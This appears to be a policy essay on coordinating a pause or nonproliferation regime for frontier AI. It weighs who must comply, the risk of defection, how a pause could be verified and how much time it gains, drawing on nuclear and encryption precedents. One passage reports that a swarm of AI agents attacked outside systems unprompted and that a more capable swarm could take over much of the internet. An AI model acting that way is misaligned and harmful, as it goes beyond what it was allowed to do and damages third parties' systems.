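A count of developers can start with the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The first five compete to train the most advanced models, while Nvidia mainly supplies their chips. Microsoft's leaders have also called for limits on AI development, and staff of two newer American developers, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, signed a letter on the subject in July. Adding the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of large-scale distillation brings the total to fourteen developers, excluding Nvidia.

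This count of fourteen is rough because it omits some developers with large computing budgets and may include some that are far behind the leaders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

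A developer that is behind the frontier cannot defeat a pause until it reaches the level where the leading developers stopped, so the number of parties that must comply depends on how long the pause lasts.

| Length of the pause | Who could overtake the paused leader by continuing to work |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | Only a rival that is almost level |
| Six months | Most of the leading American developers |
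| A year or more | The leading Chinese developers as well |
| Several years | Developers now far behind, in any country with enough chips |

A pause defined by a fixed compute threshold also has to cover more developers over time. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer that always uses a tenth as much as the leader will cross any fixed threshold 1.4 years after the leader does, and one that uses a hundredth as much will cross it after 2.9 years. Regulators could keep the number of covered developers small by instead setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date, but that threshold would rise with the frontier and could not stop the frontier from advancing.

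### The suppliers of new chips

Stopping the stock of chips from growing would require even fewer companies to cooperate. A moratorium on production would need five companies and four governments. The companies are the lithography firm ASML in the Netherlands, the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

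A pause might not need every AI chip supplier to comply, because an advanced AI chip needs both a logic chip and memory, and it can't be made if either is missing. If TSMC stopped work, most production would stop. A refusal by ASML to sell its machines would take longer to have an effect, since chip plants could keep using the ones they already own.

China's own chip industry is the main exception. Huawei already runs a data centre with roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and China would have to agree to limit its chip plants. A moratorium on production would also leave developers with the about 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. Controlling suppliers can keep new parties from gaining the ability to break a pause, but it does little to restrain the companies that already have it.

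The same suppliers matter for nonproliferation when the aim is to keep a rival state from building large clusters, but they cannot stop someone who has copied a model and needs only sixteen chips to run it.

### Holders, hosts and recipients

The number of developers able to train a dangerous model grows as the cost of training falls. In 2020, only OpenAI had a model on the scale of GPT-3. About four years later, 29 organisations did, according to a count cited by Bernardi and colleagues, so the number more than doubled each year on average. Today's largest training runs cost far more than GPT-3 did, so the number of developers able to match them may grow more slowly.

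Each holder also has to secure every copy of the weights. A developer with customers around the world may keep copies in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies. Gomes counts 30 countries whose public clouds offer the chips that AI needs, and any of these countries could host copies. The developer must also trust every staff member with access to the weights.

The potential recipients are impossible to count, since anyone might download a published model or obtain a stolen one.

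Nonproliferation can work without the agreement of would-be recipients, such as terrorist groups, as long as they cannot get the model. A pause needs fewer parties to comply, but they must sacrifice more, because the most successful developers have to give up their next product. Under nonproliferation, those developers can keep advancing, and the main sacrifice falls on developers that want to publish their models' weights.

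### What a single defector can do

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns in an interview that if even one major developer abandons a consensus on slowing down, almost as much risk remains (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

Each additional party makes it more likely that at least one will not comply. If every party has a 95% chance of complying for a year and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 77% with five parties, 49% with 14 and 23% with 29.

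The developers' decisions would not really be independent. A developer that sees a rival cheating has more reason to cheat, which makes a large voluntary agreement even more fragile. A pause enforced by governments has an important advantage over a voluntary one, because a national law can replace many corporate decisions with one. If the American and Chinese governments could each control their own companies, the fourteen decisions would become two, and the same calculation would give a 90% chance of full compliance.

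The two regimes also fail differently, because a pause is likely to collapse as a whole while nonproliferation fails one capability at a time. A developer that defies a pause still needs months of training on a large cluster to produce the forbidden model, and others can use that time to stop it or restart their own work. If they restart, the pause ends for everyone. A developer that publishes its weights ends nonproliferation of that capability immediately, but governments can still protect more advanced models.

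The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Chinese hackers used an open-weight model to attack Taiwanese government websites, and concludes that it is too late to keep developers from building hacking weapons. This is convincing for the hacking skills that published models already have, but it doesn't follow that governments should allow the release of models that are much better at hacking.

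### Whether the United States and China would be enough

An agreement between the United States and China would probably be enough for a pause of a year or two. All fourteen companies, or their parent companies, are based in one of the two countries, and about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there. The remaining 18% would be about 3.6 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 360 times the size at which hidden data centres become hard to find. The US government could pressure American companies that own chips abroad, but a longer pause would need the host countries to join.

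An agreement with China would help nonproliferation less. China could stop its companies from publishing dangerous models, which would remove one of the main sources of strong open weights and lengthen the adaptation buffer. But the two governments could not recall what is already public, and developers elsewhere would eventually catch up. The agreement would not help at all if the purpose of nonproliferation is to keep a capability from China.

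The Chinese government has so far rejected the idea of slowing down. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks this position could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about accidents, and Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

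Agreeing on the terms of a pause would be harder than agreeing on who must join. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A strict freeze at current levels would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be prepared to threaten China with "throttling", and to offer to hold back in exchange for a mutual agreement on pacing. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also reinforce the suspicion that the aim is to contain Chinese growth.

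Amodei wants to keep export controls during such talks. This creates a similar difficulty, because the United States would be asking China to accept limits on its models while restricting China's access to chips.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

For much of 2026, leading developers asked for a way to slow down together. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

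Employees of frontier AI companies gave 1,386 signatures to the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

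In September, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step and made the others conditional on wider cooperation.

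Amodei had become persuaded that the question was urgent because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

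Leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for slower development that month, but the industry has not agreed on what to slow. Leicht lists several possible standards, including limits on models' capabilities and on the share of compute used to develop new models. Some argue that even if companies agreed on a standard, the president could use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

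The Trump administration chose self-regulation instead. The accord that five of the developers and Nvidia signed on 29 September provides for four layers of control, according to Mascellino. Companies monitor their own models, a second internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent board committee receives the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signing shows that the government can bring the main American developers together quickly, but no Chinese company signed the accord.

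In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the power to pace frontier AI development. A federal law would bind every American developer, including those that reject voluntary restraint. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the law to be a minimum standard that states may exceed.

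### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic also announced in November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay gave the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

An outsider would find this claim difficult to confirm. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and kept serving customers, so its data centres would have stayed in use, and satellite images and electricity records cannot be used to distinguish that work from pretraining. The claim also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done, and only internal plans could show that it had meant to start in November.

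Embedded evaluators could examine such plans. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

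Under a pause, evaluators could use these arrangements to look for forbidden training runs. But the arrangements depend on each company's consent, and evaluators at one company cannot check another. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

The other commitments of 2026 vary in how much can be checked. The names on the July letter are public, but its signatories made no promise about how fast their own companies would advance. The accord's auditors could test whether safety controls work, but those tests would reveal little about how fast a company is advancing.

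### How much time the measures gain

The delay may seriously hurt Anthropic's competitive position and still have little effect on AI progress. Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are only a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

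The two judgements are compatible because they are about different things. Researchers can keep improving methods while the large run waits, then use the improvements once it begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow its progress beyond the effect of delaying one training run.

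Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. This would have a larger effect, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or estimated delay | Source |
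|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
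| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The wait gains only a few months because developers can continue their research with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rely on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All the estimates come from the same group's model and have wide uncertainty, so their agreement is weak evidence. None comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

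### Plan A and the proposals for domestic pacing

The AI Futures Project's own proposal, *AI 2040*, is far more ambitious. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its main scenario, Plan A, puts AI chips under joint American and Chinese control, so those two governments would make the central decisions, and developers in other countries would have a much smaller share of the chips.

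In Plan A the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project later suggested that the order could be reversed, and in August it published four options for the American government:

- **A temporary pause on improving frontier models.** Companies could, for example, have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might spend at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research.
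- **A limit on AI that does AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group would start with the simplest measures and choose either the second or third option. It believes the government could impose a pause on American companies with almost no preparation, because auditors would have only a few developers to inspect.

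The second option would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so its 5% would be 50,000 to 125,000. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks to two months. The limit would slow research considerably, but regulators would have to lower the share further to stop large training runs.

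The number of developers matters even more for the risk ceiling. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. If five companies each operated at that ceiling and their risks were independent, the total over a year would be about 45%. A government that wanted to limit the danger to the public would need to set a ceiling for the whole industry and divide it among competitors.

Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about whether a model is safe. Compute is easier to audit, although a cap on it restricts both safe and dangerous research.

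### Whether domestic restraint gives China the lead

The most common objection to these proposals is that American restraint would let China win. The Washington Free Beacon raises it against a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States and prohibit related exports. The article argues that other countries would overtake American companies just when the United States needs better tools to find and fix vulnerabilities. Under a pause on new models, defenders could still use existing ones, but their tools would not improve while attackers elsewhere continued to advance.

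The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. A domestic pause would therefore also help limit the spread of AI capabilities.

The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is disputed, and the effect fades as the gap closes. Amodei says the United States has other ways to slow China, and he supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills on chip exports. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, which is a weaker claim than saying it could survive a long pause.

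Lifland agrees that the lead is too short for domestic restraint alone to make AI safe, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland would resume development only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China by other means.

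The negotiators would have little time. In Gan's baseline, if talks failed after six months, American developers would resume work with less than two months of their six-month lead left.

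## What past arms control and technology controls show

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, either indefinitely or for a fixed number of years. Five cases are especially relevant to how long restrictions can last, who has to comply, and whether anyone notices a violation in time.

| Case | Years in force | Parties | Monitoring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 to the present | About 190 states | International inspectors | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
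| American encryption export controls | Largely ended in 2000 | US government and exporters | Export licences | Strong encryption spread anyway |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–61 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Each country's own instruments | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| New START | 2011–26 | United States and Russia | Mutual inspections until 2020 | Expired without a successor |
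| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–25 | Iran, six world powers and the EU | International inspectors | The United States left in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits |

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under arms-control treaties, rival states check that they are each keeping to an agreed limit, such as a number of missiles. Preventing the spread of AI capabilities is closer to the IAEA's task, while a pause agreed between the United States and China would be closer to arms control.

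### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire any. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This is a precedent for Matthew Barnett's worry that governments will keep extending a temporary pause, though it comes from an effort to limit the spread of a technology rather than to pause its development.

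President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, North Korea, and three countries that never joined the treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many governments.

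IAEA inspectors work to deadlines based on how long a country would need to turn its nuclear material into a bomb. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of that much within a month if the material is nearly ready to use, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. The response window for an AI pause follows the same logic, but AI capability is harder to measure than a quantity of uranium.

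The agency has still missed several secret programmes or learned of them late.

| Country | What it hid | How it came to light | Approximate time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | A decade |
| North Korea | Plutonium production | IAEA samples in 1992 | A few years |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment | An exile group in 2002 | 17 years |
| Libya | Centrifuge purchases | Foreign intelligence and a seized shipment in 2003 | 6 years |
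| Syria | A reactor | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 | 6 years |

Of the programmes listed, ordinary IAEA inspections exposed only North Korea's. The list may make inspections look less useful than they are, because it cannot include governments that never started a programme for fear of discovery. But it suggests that a regime against the spread of AI would need intelligence agencies and informants as well as inspectors at declared sites.

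Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. The IAEA spent six years trying to correct this weakness, and in 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places in countries that choose to accept it. An AI agreement that monitored only declared chips would have the same weakness as the earlier inspections.

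Enrichment has also become easier to hide. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous-diffusion plants needed, and Iran built one centrifuge plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. This change took decades. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it will fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years. The NPT's survival is therefore weak evidence that governments could contain a fixed level of AI capability for as long.

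### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. When the inspectors' samples suggested it had made more plutonium than it had declared, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors.

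The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors on site. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, which the inspectors at the frozen plutonium site could not see. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

A long time to respond helps only if governments are prepared to act during it. Other countries had almost four years between North Korea's public exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. They used diplomacy and sanctions but did not stop the programme. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), North Korea has no interest in slowing its development of missiles and other delivery systems.

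The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large computing clusters. These terms would prevent a country from leaving with the means to build what the treaty bans, as North Korea did, provided other members could enforce them against a country that refused to comply.

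The treaty's regular reviews have also become less productive. The 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty survived these failures because it has not needed renewal since 1995. If an AI agreement had a fixed term, a dispute over an unrelated crisis could prevent its extension.

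### Encryption, where the controlled item was information

Encryption software, like the weights of an AI model, is information, whereas uranium is a heavy material that is hard to produce. For decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers found the correct one in three and a half hours.

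The US export limit on encryption was fixed at 40-bit keys, and cheaper computing soon made it impractical. As these keys became easy to break, foreign customers had more reason to buy stronger products from companies outside the United States.

The software also spread without the companies' help. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Since the rules did not cover printed books, PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

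Before then, the controls mainly affected the wrong people. Ordinary users abroad received browsers with weak encryption, while anyone determined to hide their messages could download PGP. Commey's model predicts this pattern when adversaries find substitutes faster than everyone else. The weak export modes remained in some software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force secure websites to use them.

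Encryption is a good comparison for a model whose weights are already public, but a poorer one for a model its developer keeps private. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but recreating a frontier model's weights requires a large training run. Weights are also much larger than an encryption program, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that their size, which can reach terabytes, may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect.

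In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption export rules before the court could decide. American courts never settled how far the government may restrict the publication of code, and a pause that banned publishing AI training methods would probably revive the question.

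### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 resembles a voluntary pause on frontier AI. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, when test-ban talks opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. These were the only three countries with nuclear weapons then. They had no treaty and no agreed inspections, and each relied on its own instruments to detect the others' tests.

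France, which had not joined the moratorium on nuclear testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. President Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

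The Soviet tests were easy to detect, but the preparations were not. A series that large took months to organise, and the Soviet Union began preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement. This delay is an example of the restart time in Gan's model, although part of it was a political choice.

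Testing also increased after the moratorium. The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958 and 178 in 1962, the most in any year. Critics of an AI pause expect a similar jump if developers accumulate chips and ideas while they wait. But the Berlin and Cuban crises gave both sides other reasons to test during this period, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase came from the moratorium.

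The United States and the Soviet Union could not reach a permanent ban on all nuclear tests because they disagreed about how to verify it. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake without on-site inspections. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

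The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which were harder to detect. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers continued to develop weapons through underground testing for almost three decades. Governments could similarly design an AI pause that bans only training runs large enough for inspectors to find. If the compute limit were high, the pause might move AI research into smaller experiments instead of stopping it.

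### Checks between rival states

Later treaties had much better checks. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American doubts about measuring Soviet explosions delayed ratification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats the experiment as a precedent for technical cooperation between rivals.

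The 1988 experiment removed one of the main objections to a treaty, though it did not create the political will for one, since US-Soviet relations were already improving. The United States and China could run a similar trial before agreeing on any limit, for example by testing power sensors and reruns of training at one data centre in each country.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI inspections with those under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. No comparable measurement can establish that an AI system is dangerous, and experts don't yet agree on how to interpret a model's internal workings. This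 favours limiting compute, which inspectors can estimate from physical evidence, over limiting capability.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was a time-limited restraint that ran its full term. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads for ten years, and the two governments used its single option to extend it for five more. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

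The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years. Satellites and other intelligence still let each side count the other's missile silos and submarines, which are much harder to hide than a training run inside a data centre. An AI pause would probably not last that long without inspections.

Perry World House lists two main obstacles to extending New START: Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about the nuclear build-up in China, which was never a party to the treaty. As with France in 1960, a country outside the agreement made restraint less attractive to those inside. An AI pause lasting several years would face the same problem with developers outside the United States and China.

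### The Iran deal as a test of the claimed contrast

Nonproliferation agreements don't have to be open-ended. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had time limits. Iran accepted limits that the IAEA would verify in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

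The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) aimed to keep Iran at least one year from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts this breakout time at two to three months before the deal and more than 12 months under it.

The arithmetic is fairly simple. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, each of which does roughly 0.9 units a year. Iran could also have started from its permitted stockpile of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would have saved about 950 units:

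breakout time = (5,400 − 950) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year.

This leaves out the time Iran would have needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, and any time it might have saved by taking centrifuges back out of storage.

The limits were to end in stages. The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) lists the one-year breakout time among the ten-year provisions.

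| Provision | Planned end |
|---|---|
| Tightest limits on testing advanced centrifuges | July 2024 |
| Power to restore UN sanctions | October 2025 |
| Cap on centrifuges and one-year breakout time | January 2026 |
| Caps on enrichment level and stockpile | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | January 2041 |
| Ban on certain weapons-related work | None |

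The monitoring would have outlasted the limits by up to ten years. An AI pause could end the same way, with governments raising the compute limit in steps while inspectors kept checking how developers used the additional compute.

The deal collapsed long before most of these dates. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although Iran had been complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, so the one-year breakout time lasted about three and a half years instead of ten. By June 2025, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

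Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran on 28 September 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. Perry World House judges that the two countries have so far failed to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or force it to give up its nuclear programme through negotiations.

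The United States left the Iran nuclear deal openly, and IAEA reports documented Iran's breaches as they happened, so secrecy did not cause the deal's collapse. This supports Panda's view that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Better methods of inspecting data centres might make an AI agreement possible, but they would not keep a government from leaving it.

The effect of the Iran nuclear deal's expiry dates is harder to judge. The United States withdrew in the deal's third year, so the dates did not end it directly, but they were among the main American complaints. Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) describes Republican objections to the sunset clauses and to the lack of permanent dismantlement. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said he had opposed the ten-year timeline because he wanted a shorter one. An end date for an AI pause could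 cause the same dispute, with one government fearing that the pause will end too soon and another that it will last too long.

The Iran nuclear deal shows that specific nonproliferation limits can be temporary even when their aim is permanent. The parties wanted Iran never to build a bomb, and Iran's NPT obligations would have continued after the last limit expired. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA also has no end date, according to the policy site Legis1. The temporary limits were meant to restore confidence while the permanent prohibition stayed in place. A two-year delay in releasing a dangerous AI model would be different, because defences could improve enough in that time to make the prohibition unnecessary.

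Two details of the Iran nuclear deal could strengthen an AI agreement. A majority of the eight members of its Joint Commission could require access to a suspicious site, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection together. Any major party could also restore UN sanctions, which would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and a permanent member could veto that vote. By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let either the United States or China block a challenge inspection.

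Those safeguards had limits too. Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions as illegitimate. The power to restore them was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the European governments completed the process only three weeks before that. When an enforcement power has an end date, governments can be forced to decide whether to use it, even when waiting might give negotiators a better chance.

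### Setting an AI pause by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal for an AI pause borrows its central idea, breakout time, from the Iran deal. Governments would choose which models and how many chips to permit so that building a dangerous system would take at least two to three years. The proposal defines a dangerous system as an AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

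A pause could permit a more capable model in exchange for a tighter limit on chips, much as the Iran deal traded centrifuges against the uranium stockpile. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits a less capable model, Claude Fable 5.0, with twice as many.

The target breakout time is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. If an estimate were three times too long, an expected breakout time of three years would actually be one year, but an expected one year would be only four months.

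One difference from uranium is that AI can speed up its own development. A centrifuge enriches the last kilogram no faster than the first, while each better model can help researchers build the next one. Suppose a breakout would take T months at the starting speed, but progress doubles in speed every d months. The actual time is then:

t = d × log₂(1 + T × ln 2 / d)

A breakout that would take 36 months at constant speed takes 19 months if the speed of progress doubles every year, 14 months if it doubles every six months, and 10 months if it doubles every three months. The last case falls below the one-year minimum that the proposal aims for, so the safety margin would be enough for moderate but not very fast acceleration.

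Iran also gave up much less than AI companies would in an equivalent reduction. It had no bomb and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage. The same reduction in AI would take roughly 13 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents out of use, and companies use those chips to serve customers every day.

New chips would be easier to control than new centrifuges. ASML makes only about 60 of its extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, while centrifuge parts have suppliers in the West, China and Russia. The Iran deal is therefore a better comparison for limiting future chips than for dealing with those already sold.

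Inspectors could calculate Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from the number of its centrifuges and the weight of its uranium. Nobody has a comparable formula for how far today's models are from one that can improve itself. Two governments with different estimates could each believe the other was asking for too much or too little, and they would have no measurement to settle the disagreement.

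According to the proposal, the Iran deal failed for political reasons unrelated to its use of breakout time, and China would be a less difficult partner than Iran. The first point is mostly right, though American critics did object that the one-year breakout time would expire too soon. The second overlooks how much more powerful China is than Iran. The United States could threaten Iran with crippling sanctions and air strikes, and even that did not secure lasting compliance. It has no such leverage over China, so a pause would depend more on both governments wanting it.

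### Past cooperation between the United States and China

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper from the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues draw on past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits of joint verification. They recommend turning general goals into specific claims that each country can check, and describe three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

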